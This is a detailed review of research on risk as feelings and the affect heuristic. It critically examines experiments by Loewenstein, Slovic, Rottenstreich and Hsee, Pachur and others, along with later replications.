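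Researchers studying floods and earthquakes did ask people how likely they thought another disaster was. People who have been through one, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance, and Kunreuther and co-workers found in 1978 that this remained true after they controlled for those judgments of likelihood. Loewenstein and colleagues took this as a sign that experience works through feeling. But Birnbaum's objection to the exposure experiments applies here too. Survey answers measure belief imperfectly, so controlling for them doesn't remove all of the belief's influence.

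A consumer experiment by Shiv and Huber comes closer to testing the mechanism. People chose between two products, one with a dull drawback, such as a higher price, and the other with a worrying one, such as a computer's lack of protection against power failures. When the researchers encouraged people to think about their feelings, the worrying drawback counted for more, unless they also told people not to imagine using the product. This fits the idea that feelings about a risk depend on picturing it, although worry about losing a computer file is much milder than dread.

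### Probability

Halving the chance of a loss halves its contribution to expected utility. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that fear responds much less to changes in probability because it depends on a mental picture of the outcome. Someone's picture of winning the state lottery is about the same whether the odds are one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, but it changes a good deal if the prize is $10 million rather than $10,000.

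Several laboratories tested this with electric shocks in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers told participants how likely they were to receive a shock at the end of a countdown, then measured their heart rate and sweating as they waited. People's bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger shock, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero. Lazarus himself co-authored one of these studies, in 1972.

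However, arousal is not the same as fear. A person who is certain to get a shock may be aroused by dread, while one with an even chance may be aroused partly by suspense. Participants may also have doubted the stated odds. They made no choices, so the experiments cannot show that fear insensitive to probability leads to choices that are also insensitive to it.

Weber and Hsee asked people how much they would pay for various risky investments and how worried they would be while waiting for the result. Prices varied significantly with the probability of gains and losses, but worry did not. Loewenstein and colleagues present this as a dissociation, but the evidence for it is weak. The test statistics were 4.64 for prices and 1.69 for worry, which correspond to effects of about 2.2 and 1.3 standard errors, so the two effects could easily be the same size.

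Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) found a much larger contrast in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people the most they would pay to avoid a chance of either losing $20 or receiving a brief, painful shock, and varied the probability.

| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1 per cent chance | Price at a 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

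People offered less than 50 per cent more to avoid the shock when it became 99 times as likely. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth about $10, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of it is worth about 10 cents on average, but people offered 70 times that. They also overpaid to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, but only by a factor of five. Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar difference with pleasant outcomes, as students' valuations of a $500 tuition discount varied more with probability than their valuations of a $500 coupon towards a dream trip to Paris and Rome.

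Loewenstein and colleagues used these results to explain why small probabilities get such large decision weights, which prospect theory only describes. On their account, people start to worry when the chance of something bad rises above zero, and further increases add little to the worry. That would also explain why, in a 1987 study by Viscusi and Magat, people would pay considerably more to reduce the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. The first reduction is half as large as the second, but only the first lets people stop worrying.

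### Kisses, money and side effects

Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments did not replicate. They asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When people imagined getting their choice for certain, 35 per cent preferred the kiss. When they imagined only a 1 per cent chance of getting it, 70 per cent did. In *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories, Klein and colleagues (2018) put the same choice to 7,218 people. This time 51 per cent preferred the kiss when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. The original percentages represent only 7 of 20 people and 14 of 20, so a few unusual participants could have produced the effect.

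The failed replication does not directly test the shock prices, because it involved a choice about a pleasant outcome, whereas the shock prices were payments to avoid an unpleasant one. But FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat anything in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Related work by Hsee and Rottenstreich has replicated a little better. They reported in 2004 that the amount of something affects people's valuations less when that thing evokes feeling. According to FORRT, Feldman and Tam repeated one of those studies in 2021 and again found that monetary value mattered less for music books than for cash. The effect was small, explaining 2 per cent of the variation in the original and 1 per cent in the repeat.

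McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, accepted the pattern but disagreed that feelings explain it. People can multiply a $20 loss by a 1 per cent chance, at least roughly, but they can't do the same with a shock, which has no number attached. They argued that people therefore respond less to probability whenever the outcome is something other than money, whether or not it stirs any feeling. Their objection also applies to the music books, and to the tuition discount if students thought of the discount as money and the trip as a thing.

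In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students to imagine an illness that two drugs treated equally well, and to state how much extra, in Swiss francs, they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects. Each student then chose between drugs that might cause different side effects, and between lotteries that might lose them the amounts that student had named.

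Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. She has to choose between a drug with a 15 per cent chance of fever and one with a 10 per cent chance of insomnia. By those prices, the expected loss is 3 francs for the fever drug and 2.50 for the insomnia drug. She will take the insomnia drug if she goes by expected value, but the fever drug if she ignores the probabilities and avoids the worse outcome. In the corresponding choice between lotteries, she faces a 15 per cent chance of losing 20 francs or a 10 per cent chance of losing 25.

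Students reversed their preference between a drug problem and the matching lottery 46 per cent of the time. Pachur and colleagues called this difference the affect gap. In a second study, 80 students chose between chances of winning hotel amenities, such as a sea view, and in a third, 96 students faced the side effects again. For each student, the researchers worked out whether expected value or the outcomes alone better explained the choices. The table gives the percentage of students whom each rule fitted best. It omits those whom neither rule fitted, who made up a quarter to a third of students in the first study and only a few in the later ones.

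| Study | Expected value, money | Expected value, side effects or amenities | Outcomes alone, money | Outcomes alone, side effects or amenities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, 40 students | 60 | 30 | 5 | 45 |
| Hotel amenities, 80 students | 94 | 59 | 4 | 39 |
| Side effects, 96 students | 73 | 20 | 21 | 76 |

People often choose differently when they face the same gamble twice, so some reversals are only noise. But noise should produce reversals in both directions. In the first study, when the two rules favoured different options, 86 per cent of reversals went the same way, with students following expected value when the choice involved money and considering only the outcomes when it involved side effects.

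A harder problem is that the prices may not have matched how bad students found the side effects. The median student would pay only 50 francs to avoid memory loss and 35 to avoid depression. Students also said memory loss would upset them more than losing the amount they had named for it, rating the two 9.5 and 7.5 out of 10. If the prices understated the worse side effects most, some students who seemed to ignore probability were weighing it correctly. For example, if insomnia is really as bad as losing 40 francs, its average cost is 4 francs, and the fever drug is the better choice. Pachur and colleagues checked this by using the ratings of upset in place of the prices, and classified the students in much the same way.

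In the third study, they also recorded what students looked at by putting each outcome and probability behind a box that opened when clicked. On average, students clicked on outcomes 5.6 times and probabilities 5.5 times in the money problems, but only 4.5 and 4.0 times in the side-effect problems. Clicks on probabilities therefore fell by 28 per cent and clicks on outcomes by 20 per cent. Most of the change was a general drop in looking, and four clicks are enough to open every probability box once. The usual name for this effect, "probability neglect", is an exaggeration if it means that people never see the odds.

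Pachur's team had two answers to McGraw, Shafir and Todorov. In related work by Suter, people remained less sensitive to probability even when they saw the side effects next to their equivalents in money. In the third study, choices between more upsetting side effects were less sensitive to probability than choices between milder ones, although all were presented in words. Fuławka and Pachur (2022), in *An Affective Probability Weighting Function for Risky Choice with Nonmonetary Outcomes*, pursued the second point with data from three experiments on drugs. In one, people weighted the mildest side effects almost in proportion to their probability, but hardly took probability into account for the most upsetting ones. In another, where each drug had two side effects with probabilities below 10 per cent, the weights hardly varied with probability.

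The contrast between money and things does not easily explain these results. But more upsetting side effects are usually also worse, and Fuławka and Pachur used the same ratings of upset to measure both how upsetting a side effect was and how bad it was. People may attend less to probability when more is at stake, whether or not they feel strongly. *Beyond Lotteries*, which continues this research, reports an eye-tracking study in which 68 people looked at probabilities less, and avoided risk more, as the worst outcome became more upsetting. That study has the same ambiguity. For pleasant outcomes, Fuławka and Pachur describe the evidence as "scant and mixed", which agrees with Klein and colleagues' findings about the kiss.

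### Nearness in time

A risk usually becomes more frightening as it approaches, even if it becomes no more likely or severe. In 1971 Breznitz told people that they would receive a strong electric shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. The average heart rate was lower in the 12-minute group than in the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. In 1976 Monat used waits of 1, 3 and 12 minutes and found that the shorter the wait, the greater the arousal and reported anxiety. Loewenstein and colleagues remark that an animal equally afraid of near and distant dangers would not survive long.

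Thinking could also explain these results. In Folkins's experiment at Lazarus's laboratory, people who waited several minutes for a shock said they had used the time to reassure themselves. If Breznitz's 12-minute group did the same, they were calmer because they had come to judge the shock less dangerous, and their fear and their assessment of the risk fell together.

Ned Welch, who co-wrote the 2001 paper, studied embarrassment instead of shocks, and choices instead of bodily reactions. He offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine accepted and 49 declined. When the time came, he let all of them change their minds. Six of the nine volunteers withdrew, and none of the 49 stepped forward. If students had merely been answering carelessly, some of the 49 should have volunteered.

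The students who withdrew may have done so for reasons other than fear. A week ahead, a student may think about what a good sport she would be, then realize on the day that she doesn't know any jokes. Liberman and Trope found that people give practical considerations more weight as an action draws near, and Loewenstein and colleagues concede that this effect probably overlaps with last-minute fear in many situations.

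Welch's next study dealt with this better. He repeated the offer, but first showed about half of the students two minutes of Stanley Kubrick's horror film *The Shining*, which could not change the class, the joke or the dollar on offer.

| | No film (30 students) | Film (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of telling the joke, out of 10 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Agreed a week ahead | 33 per cent | 6 per cent |
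| Agreed on the day | 13 per cent | 0 per cent |

The fear produced by the film is incidental affect, a feeling whose source is unrelated to the choice, and its effect is good evidence that feelings can change what people do about a risk. The numbers are small, with ten students against two in the first decision. Fear also affects judgement, so the students may have expected the joke to go worse after watching the film. In that case the film would have affected their choices through their evaluation, which the model also allows. Welch's results would have been more informative if he had also asked students how badly they thought the joke would go.

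### Fears that evolution may have prepared

Some fears come more easily than others. Caged rats that have never met a cat show fear at the smell of cat fur. Öhman found in the 1980s that people more readily learned to fear pictures of snakes and spiders than pictures of flowers, mushrooms or geometric shapes. Cook and Mineka found the same selectivity in monkeys. Monkeys raised in cages did not fear snakes until they saw a wild-raised monkey react to one with fear, and then they became afraid almost at once. They did not learn to fear flowers from a film in which a monkey seemed equally afraid of a flower.

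Loewenstein and colleagues infer that people may feel little fear of dangers too recent for evolution to have prepared them for, such as cars, guns, cigarettes and hamburgers. Conversely, people may be terrified by a caged spider or a height behind a railing even though they know they are safe. These fears can also persist after they seem to have been unlearned. Researchers have revived an apparently extinguished fear by cutting connections between the amygdala and the cortex, which suggests that the cortex had been suppressing it.

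The argument from prepared learning is stronger for spiders than for cars, because people's lack of fear of cars has a simpler possible explanation. Most people have travelled by car thousands of times without harm, and Zajonc's later account of mere exposure, in which an animal learns that a familiar thing has no bad consequences, would predict that they feel safe in one. Prepared learning would be the better explanation if people with equally little experience of cars and snakes learned to fear snakes faster. Loewenstein and colleagues also acknowledge a dissenting paper by McNally on whether people are biologically prepared in this way.

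### From fear to behaviour

The experiments on probability and nearness mostly concern what causes fear. The claim that evaluation affects behaviour partly through fear also needs evidence about what fear causes. Loewenstein and colleagues began with patients who seem to lack the relevant feelings, including Damasio's gamblers with frontal lobe damage and people who had undergone lobotomies. Freeman and Watts, who performed many lobotomies, wrote in 1942 that their patients still had imagination and lively feelings, but that the two were no longer connected. The patients were impulsive and took risks. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that such cases are not conclusive, since the same injury could have damaged feelings and foresight separately.

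Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman avoided this problem by studying ordinary people who varied in how anxious they were. The more anxious people preferred safer options when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for someone else. If anxiety made people cautious by making them think bad outcomes more likely, they should have been cautious on the other person's behalf too. The result fits the idea that people avoid risks partly to escape their own unease, although the participants may have been trying to guess what the other person would want.

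In a study of their own, Loewenstein's team asked 115 college students to imagine sitting in a taxi and discovering that the driver was drunk. No other transport was available, and the destination was a five-mile walk away. On scales from 0 to 5, the students rated how worried they would be if they stayed in the taxi and how likely they were to get out, then predicted the answers of the average student at their university. They rated their own worry at 3.71 and the average student's at 3.16, and their own likelihood of getting out at 2.93 and the average student's at 2.39. The more students' ratings of their own worry exceeded those they gave the average student, the more their ratings of their own likelihood of leaving tended to do so, with a correlation of 0.58.

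That correlation means that differences in worry account for about a third of the variation in the decision, but it does not show that worry caused the decision. Students who pride themselves on being sensible may rate themselves above the average student on anything to do with drunk drivers. The students were also not asked how likely they thought a crash was. If some thought they saw the danger more clearly than their classmates, they would expect to worry more and to get out more often, and their assessment of the risk alone would explain both answers. The students were also only imagining the taxi ride, so they were predicting a feeling, and their ratings are closer to anticipated emotion than to the anticipatory emotion the theory is about.

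A recent replication supports the link from feeling to judgement more than the link from feeling to choice. Lerner and Keltner had reported that fearful people judge risks more pessimistically and make more cautious choices, while angry people do the reverse. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025) repeated three of their experiments closely, with 780 Americans. Emotional disposition was related to people's optimism about risks in general as Lerner and Keltner had predicted, but not to their preference for risky options. These findings concern how fearful people usually are, not how afraid they feel when they choose, so someone who is seldom afraid may still refuse to fly because the sight of the aircraft frightens him.

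Feeling bad does not always make people cautious. Bennett (2024), in *Chasing emotional losses*, repeatedly asked people how they felt while they made risky decisions, in experiments with 329 and 524 participants. The worse they felt, the more risks they took. The 2001 model can accommodate this because it allows a feeling to push behaviour either way, but for the same reason it predicts little. Loewenstein and colleagues had a more specific answer available in an experiment by Raghunathan and Pham, who found that anxious people preferred low risks with low rewards and sad people preferred high risks with high rewards. Bennett asked only how good or bad people felt, so the ratings could not distinguish sadness about the last loss from fear of the next.

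## The affect heuristic and how it differs from the risk-as-feelings hypothesis

The affect heuristic, the shortcut that Slovic's group proposed, needs only an overall impression of a thing as good or bad and does not depend on distinguishing sadness from fear. Slovic, Peters and colleagues call this impression a "faint whisper of emotion" in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*.

### From a tagged image to a judgement

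Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people's mental images of things acquire good and bad feelings, or "tags", through experience. These images can be sounds, smells or words as well as pictures. To judge something, a person consults her "affective pool", which holds all the tags on her images of it, including those she is not aware of, and bases her judgment on the overall impression.

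Suppose a woman has to say how risky pesticides are. She could find out how poisonous they are, how much of them she eats, and how many people they harm. But she may instead think of a skull on a label and a field of dead bees, get a bad feeling about pesticides, and answer "very risky". She has answered an easier question, how she feels about pesticides. According to Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Kahneman and Frederick called this kind of replacement attribute substitution and saw the affect heuristic as a basic case of it.

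Researchers can measure the tags by word association. They give people a phrase such as "San Diego", ask several times for the first image that comes to mind, and then ask them to rate each image from −2 to +2. In an example from Slovic and colleagues, one person's ratings for her images of San Diego, which included good beaches and the zoo, added up to 10, while those for her images of Denver, which included a busy airport, added up to 1. In a 1991 study, totals like these predicted where people went on holiday during the next 18 months. This doesn't show that feeling produced the choice, since someone who wants to swim has a good reason both to rate beaches highly and to go to San Diego.

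Affective tags can also outlast the information that produced them. In 1998 Sherman and colleagues taught people Chinese characters, saying that half had pleasant meanings such as "beauty" and half had unpleasant ones such as "disease". People then preferred the pleasant characters 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers announced that the true meanings were neutral, such as "desk" and "linen", people learned the new meanings but kept their old preferences.

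### Epstein's two modes of thinking

Slovic's group took its wider framework from the psychologist Seymour Epstein, who argued in 1994 that people understand the world through two modes of thinking that run in parallel and influence each other. In the experiential mode, which is fast and mostly automatic, people rely on images, metaphors and stories that have feelings attached. An event brings to mind similar past events and the feelings that went with them, and people tend to do whatever they expect will bring back the pleasant feelings and avoid the unpleasant ones. In the rational mode, which Slovic's group calls analytic, people follow rules of logic and evidence, slowly and with effort.

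Denes-Raj and Epstein showed in 1994 that people's feelings about the odds can conflict with what they know about them. People could win $1 by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. One bowl held 1 red bean among 10, and the other held 7 among 100. Many chose the larger bowl, and said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. Slovic and colleagues call this "imaging the numerator", because people picture the winning beans and neglect the total.

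In a 2000 study by Slovic and colleagues, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a mental patient. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41 per cent refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21 per cent when they read that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of doing so. In follow-up studies, the first wording brought frightening images to mind, such as "some guy going crazy and killing someone", while the second brought to mind one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody.

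These results show that pictures matter, but they are weaker evidence that feelings do. Yamagishi found in 1997 that people considered a disease that kills 1,286 people out of every 10,000 more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 per cent of the population, although the first kills about half as many. People may have been moved by the thought of 1,286 deaths, or may just have noticed that 1,286 is larger than 24.14.

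### Why people think dangerous things are useless

The affect heuristic grew out of a puzzle in early research on risk. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and others found that the more beneficial people think an activity is, the less risky they think it is. People regard smoking and food additives as very risky and not very useful, and vaccines and X-rays as the reverse. Yet the benefit of an X-ray, a clear picture of a broken bone, is different from its risk, a dose of radiation. If anything, actual risk and benefit should rise together, since societies tend to ban dangerous activities that are useless but tolerate those that bring large benefits.

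Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, found that the inverse relationship was linked to a person's overall evaluation of the activity. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high. Liking could determine both judgements, or, as Finucane and colleagues pointed out, people might reach the same answers by analysis, if they understood "risky" to mean "risky after allowing for the benefits" and rated the net result each time.

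To test this, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia to rate 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, from 1 to 7 for their risk to Australian society and, separately, for their benefit. About half of the students had to answer within 5.2 seconds, timed by a clock on the screen. The researchers expected time pressure to limit these students' analysis and make them rely more on feeling, which should strengthen the inverse relationship. They calculated the relationship in several ways.

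| Correlation between judged risk and judged benefit | With the clock | Without the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings, compared across the 23 items | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| One student's ratings, compared across 21 items (average student) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Different students' ratings of the same item (average item) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the inverse relationship "increased greatly" under time pressure. This is true only of the last row, where the correlation for alcoholic drinks, for example, was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. The average ratings hardly changed. The difference for individual students had a one-tailed p-value of 0.05, or about 0.1 on the usual two-tailed test. The second row leaves out cigarettes and solar power, which students rated so extremely that they dominated the averages.

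Still, every measure of the correlation became stronger under time pressure, even though haste usually makes answers more erratic, which would weaken it. It is less clear that the time limit separated feeling from analysis. Students without a limit spent only about 5.5 seconds on each item, compared with 4.4 for the hurried ones, and 5.5 seconds is too short to weigh the costs and benefits of water fluoridation.

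### Changing one judgement by informing people about the other

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues had students at the University of Oregon rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rate them again. The paper reports both 213 and 219 students, and the group sizes add up to 219. Each group's passages made only one of four points: that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high or that the benefits were low. The high-risk passage on nuclear power described Chernobyl and waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. The high-benefit passage described almost unlimited electricity without imported oil.

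If people judge both risk and benefit from one feeling, a passage about risk should also change their view of the benefits. After students read that nuclear power was safe, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage had not mentioned benefits. Across the 12 combinations of technology and passage, the shift in the judgement the passage addressed correlated at −0.75 with the shift in the other judgement.

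Individual students were much less predictable. The passages changed the judgement they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other judgement moved as predicted in 45 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 23 per cent and stayed the same in 31 per cent.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, using the same passages with 1,552 people, half American and half British. The correlation across the 12 combinations was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. The table shows the change, on the same 10-point scale, in the judgement that the passage did not address.

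| Passage | Other judgement | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

People who read that a technology had few benefits judged it less beneficial but not riskier. The original experiment's two exceptions to the prediction were also low-benefit passages, on nuclear power and food preservatives. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may be too dull to produce much feeling, and that people may know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous. The first explanation could reconcile these results with the heuristic, but testing it would require measuring people's feelings after they read each passage, which neither team did.

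### Could something other than feeling be responsible?

The replication confirms that information about risk changes people's judgement of benefit. It does not show that feeling connects the two, as Efendic and colleagues stress. Suppose a single hidden quantity A lies behind both judgements, and nothing else connects them. The correlation between judged risk R and judged benefit B is then the product of their correlations with A:

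r(R, B) = r(R, A) × r(B, A)

If a person's judgements of benefit correlate with A at 0.67 and her judgements of risk correlate with A at −0.67, the two sets of judgements will correlate at −0.45, as they did for the average student under time pressure. But the calculation would be the same whether A were a feeling, a reasoned opinion, or trust in the companies concerned.

One possible explanation for the link between risk and benefit ratings is the meaning of the words. People may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", so that anyone with a settled opinion of food preservatives will express it on both scales. Finucane's students also had to judge how beneficial each technology was "to US society as a whole". A student who has just read that nuclear waste must be guarded for thousands of years could reasonably subtract the cost of guarding it from the benefit, which is the net judgement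 that the experiments were meant to rule out.

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested another explanation for the pattern, that rating risk and benefit together invites people to contrast the two. They had 575 young Swedes rate 64 activities. Some rated both risk and benefit, some only risk and some only benefit. The average ratings correlated at −0.85 when the same people rated both, and at −0.86 when different people rated each. Contrasting the two scales therefore does not cause the pattern, but people who rate only benefits can still subtract the risks in their heads.

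Some of the correlation also came from the list of activities. In a second study with the same list, the riskiest activities included ecstasy, cocaine and smoking, and the safest were reading and resting. Doctors would also rate cocaine as more dangerous and less beneficial than reading. When Skagerlund and colleagues looked at recreation alone, the correlation was only −0.35. Other studies of a single activity also find weak correlations. In *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, Watson, Zizzo and Fleming (2016) surveyed 1,395 British people about illegal downloading and found that perceived legal risk and perceived benefit correlated at −0.15 for music and −0.20 for electronic books.

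A better way to test the role of feeling is to change it without giving any information about the thing judged. Västfjäll and co-workers did this in 2014 by putting people in a bad mood, and found that their judgements of risk and benefit became more strongly opposed. Efendic and colleagues only asked their American participants about their mood, and found the opposition slightly stronger in those who felt more pleasant. Few of these participants felt bad, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but together they leave the effect of mood unclear. Efendic also reported in 2021 that changing how easily people could recall examples of a danger affected their risk judgements more than changing their feelings did.

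Hsee and Kunreuther came closer to isolating feeling in 2000. They asked people how much they would pay to insure an antique clock during a move. The clock was broken beyond repair, and the insurance would pay $100 if it were lost. People would pay twice as much if they loved the clock as if they had no special feeling for it, although the $100 would be worth the same to them either way. The money could not bring the clock back, so it is hard to see why it would matter more to someone who was upset, as an economist might argue.

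### Toxicologists and people who like to think

To test whether people use the affect heuristic because they lack knowledge, Slovic and colleagues studied members of the British Toxicological Society in 1999. The toxicologists' judgments of risk and benefit showed the usual inverse relationship. In a further study, the toxicologists gave 30 chemical items, such as benzene, aspirin and second-hand cigarette smoke, a quick intuitive rating from bad to good. They then judged the risk of a very small exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would begin to worry. The researchers reasoned that these risks should all be low and nearly equal, and so unrelated to the intuitive ratings. But 95 of the 97 toxicologists judged the risk higher for chemicals they had rated as worse, with a median correlation of −0.50.

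The toxicologists may still have thought tiny exposures safe. A correlation depends on the order of the ratings, so someone who rated every risk as either negligible or almost negligible could still have a correlation of −0.50. The order may also have come from knowledge. A toxicologist who calls dioxin "bad" has learned that from evidence, and may think that regulators are more likely to have set the safe level too high for dioxin than for aspirin. In 1992 Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic found that toxicologists took account of how much of a cancer-causing substance people were exposed to, while the public tended to think any amount was quite risky. So experts' feelings may influence their judgements without stopping them from using what they know.

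Ganzach's 2001 study of financial analysts suggests that people rely less on affect when they know more about what they are judging. The analysts expected unfamiliar shares they thought good to have high returns and low risk, as the affect heuristic predicts. When they knew the shares, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk, as finance textbooks teach.

Another way to test the heuristic is to compare people who think more with people who think less. Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 Swedish students a test of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist an obvious wrong answer. Students who scored higher tended to show a weaker inverse relationship between their judgments of risk and benefit. The correlation was 0.44, or 0.32 after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. With so few students, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about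 zero to nearly 0.6.

A much larger study found the opposite. Sleboda and Lagerkvist asked 3,228 Swedes about five technologies: gene technology for plants, gene technology for stem cells, pesticides, food additives and vaccines. They also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. People high in need for cognition showed the inverse relationship, with a correlation of −0.39 between the perceived benefit and harm of pesticides to humans. Among people low in it, the correlation was positive, at 0.42. The other technologies gave similar results. Sleboda and Lagerkvist had predicted that people who enjoy thinking would connect risk and benefit less.

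Careless answering could explain the positive correlations, which otherwise look like evidence against a shortcut for people who avoid effort. People low in need for cognition gave every technology average ratings between 6.4 and 7.5 out of 11 for both harm and benefit. Someone who tends to choose high numbers whatever the question will rate both highly, which helps produce a positive correlation. The same habit would lower the person's need for cognition score, because 18 of the scale's 30 statements express a dislike of thinking. Someone who strongly agreed with all 30 would score 78, well inside the low group, whose scores were about 87 or lower. If so, the study provides little evidence about the heuristic in people who dislike thinking, but it does show that people who like thinking still associate higher risk with lower benefit.

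Townsend, Spence and Knowles (2013), in *Investigating the operation of the affect heuristic*, tested more directly whether the heuristic is automatic. They gave 149 students Finucane's timed task on nuclear power and climate change, along with tests of unconscious association. In the association tests, students had to press a key quickly for some words and ignore others. A student who presses faster when nuclear power shares a key with pleasant words presumably associates the two. These tests did not predict the students' ratings in the timed task, but the feelings the students had described in a questionnaire did. Townsend and colleagues concluded that the heuristic may be mainly deliberate. However, one questionnaire may predict another better than a reaction time does, and they acknowledge that other measures of association might give a different result.

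### Numbers that mean little by themselves

Slovic's group extended the heuristic from opinions about technology to the way people use numbers. In the 1980s Slovic and Amos Tversky had asked people to rate the attractiveness of simple gambles from 0 to 20. A 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 received an average rating of 9.4. When the researchers made the gamble worse by adding a five-cent loss if the player did not win, the average rose to 14.9. With a 25-cent loss instead, it was 11.7.

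The five-cent loss cuts the average winnings from $1.75 to about $1.71, so no one who calculates the averages should prefer the gamble that includes it. Yet people rated that gamble higher and were also more likely to choose it. Slovic and colleagues had 96 students choose between a gamble and a certain $2. About 33 per cent chose the gamble with no loss, and about 61 per cent of a separate group chose the gamble with the five-cent loss.

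Their explanation depends on how precisely a piece of information produces a good or bad impression. People know that 7 in 36 is a poor chance, because probabilities run from 0 to 1 and one half is the obvious midpoint. They do not know whether $9 is a good prize until they have something to compare it with. Next to a loss of five cents, $9 looks excellent. Research on how people form impressions of others suggests that they average the pieces of information and give more weight to the precise ones. If s₁ and s₂ are the impressions that the odds and the prize make, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights, the overall impression is

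I = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Suppose the odds make an impression of 6 out of 20 and have a weight of 4, while the prize makes a vague impression of 12 and has a weight of 1. The gamble then scores 7.2. If the small loss raises the impression of the prize to 18 and its weight to 4, the gamble scores 12.

Hsee called this property evaluability and showed that it can reverse people's preferences. He asked people to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the one with 20,000 entries. But when separate groups saw one each, people would pay more for the one with 10,000, because they could tell that a torn cover was bad but not whether 20,000 entries was a lot.

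The same principle explains what Slovic and colleagues call proportion dominance, the strong effect of stating a quantity as a percentage of something. In an unpublished study, Slovic asked separate groups how strongly they would support buying new airport safety equipment, on a scale from 0 to 20. One group learned that the equipment would save 150 lives, and the others that it would save some percentage of 150 lives at risk.

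| Benefit described | Lives saved | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| 150 lives | 150 | 10.4 |
| 98 per cent of 150 lives | 147 | 13.6 |
| 95 per cent of 150 lives | about 143 | 12.9 |
| 90 per cent of 150 lives | 135 | 11.7 |
| 85 per cent of 150 lives | about 128 | 10.9 |

Only the groups told that the equipment would save 98 or 95 per cent of 150 lives supported it significantly more than the group told it would save 150 lives. Slovic and colleagues explain that 98 per cent is obviously close to the best possible result, while saving 150 lives is good in a vaguer way. A more charitable explanation is that people who read "150 lives" did not know how many others the equipment would fail to save, and suspected that it worked badly. That doubt would be sensible, but it would not be a reason to value 150 lives less than 147. In related 1997 research by Fetherstonhaugh and others, the number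 of lives mattered more when people compared two programmes directly.

Fetherstonhaugh's team also described psychophysical numbing, in which people respond less to each additional death as the number of deaths grows. The difference between no deaths and one seems larger than the difference between 570 and 670. If how bad the deaths felt grew with the square root of their number, the first death would add 1 unit, and the hundred deaths between 570 and 670 would add only about 2.

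Evaluability also fits the opposite pattern that Rottenstreich and Hsee found with electric shocks, where people paid too little attention to probability. People have a clear and strong feeling about a shock, so the shock outweighs its probability, while $9 produces so little feeling that the probability outweighs it. But such an explanation can fit any result unless researchers measure beforehand how clear a feeling each piece of information produces. For example, Slovic and Tversky first predicted the effect of the gamble's small loss from the idea that people give more weight to information that is easy to match to the scale they are using, which doesn't involve feeling. Slovic and colleagues later reinterpreted the effect as affective.

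### Two meanings of "risk as feelings"

Slovic and Peters's group uses "risk as feelings" for people's fast, intuitive reactions to danger, which it contrasts with "risk as analysis". The group accepts that fear plays a part but concentrates on affect, a fainter feeling, which it thinks usually helps. People used intuition to judge whether an animal was safe to approach long before anyone had a theory of probability. Drawing on Damasio, the group also argues that analysis itself needs guidance from feeling. Feeling misleads people when advertisers manipulate it, or when the consequences are unlike anything they have experienced, as with young smokers who do not foresee addiction.

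Loewenstein and colleagues, by contrast, used the phrase "risk as feelings" mainly for fear that overrides a person's own assessment. Slovic and colleagues say that the two ideas have much in common, and the 2001 model, like the affect heuristic, lets feelings influence how a person evaluates a risk. But the model also lets feelings affect behaviour without changing the evaluation, which the heuristic does not require. The heuristic explains why a person thinks nuclear power is dangerous, while the risk-as-feelings hypothesis also explains why someone who thinks flying is safe will not board a plane.

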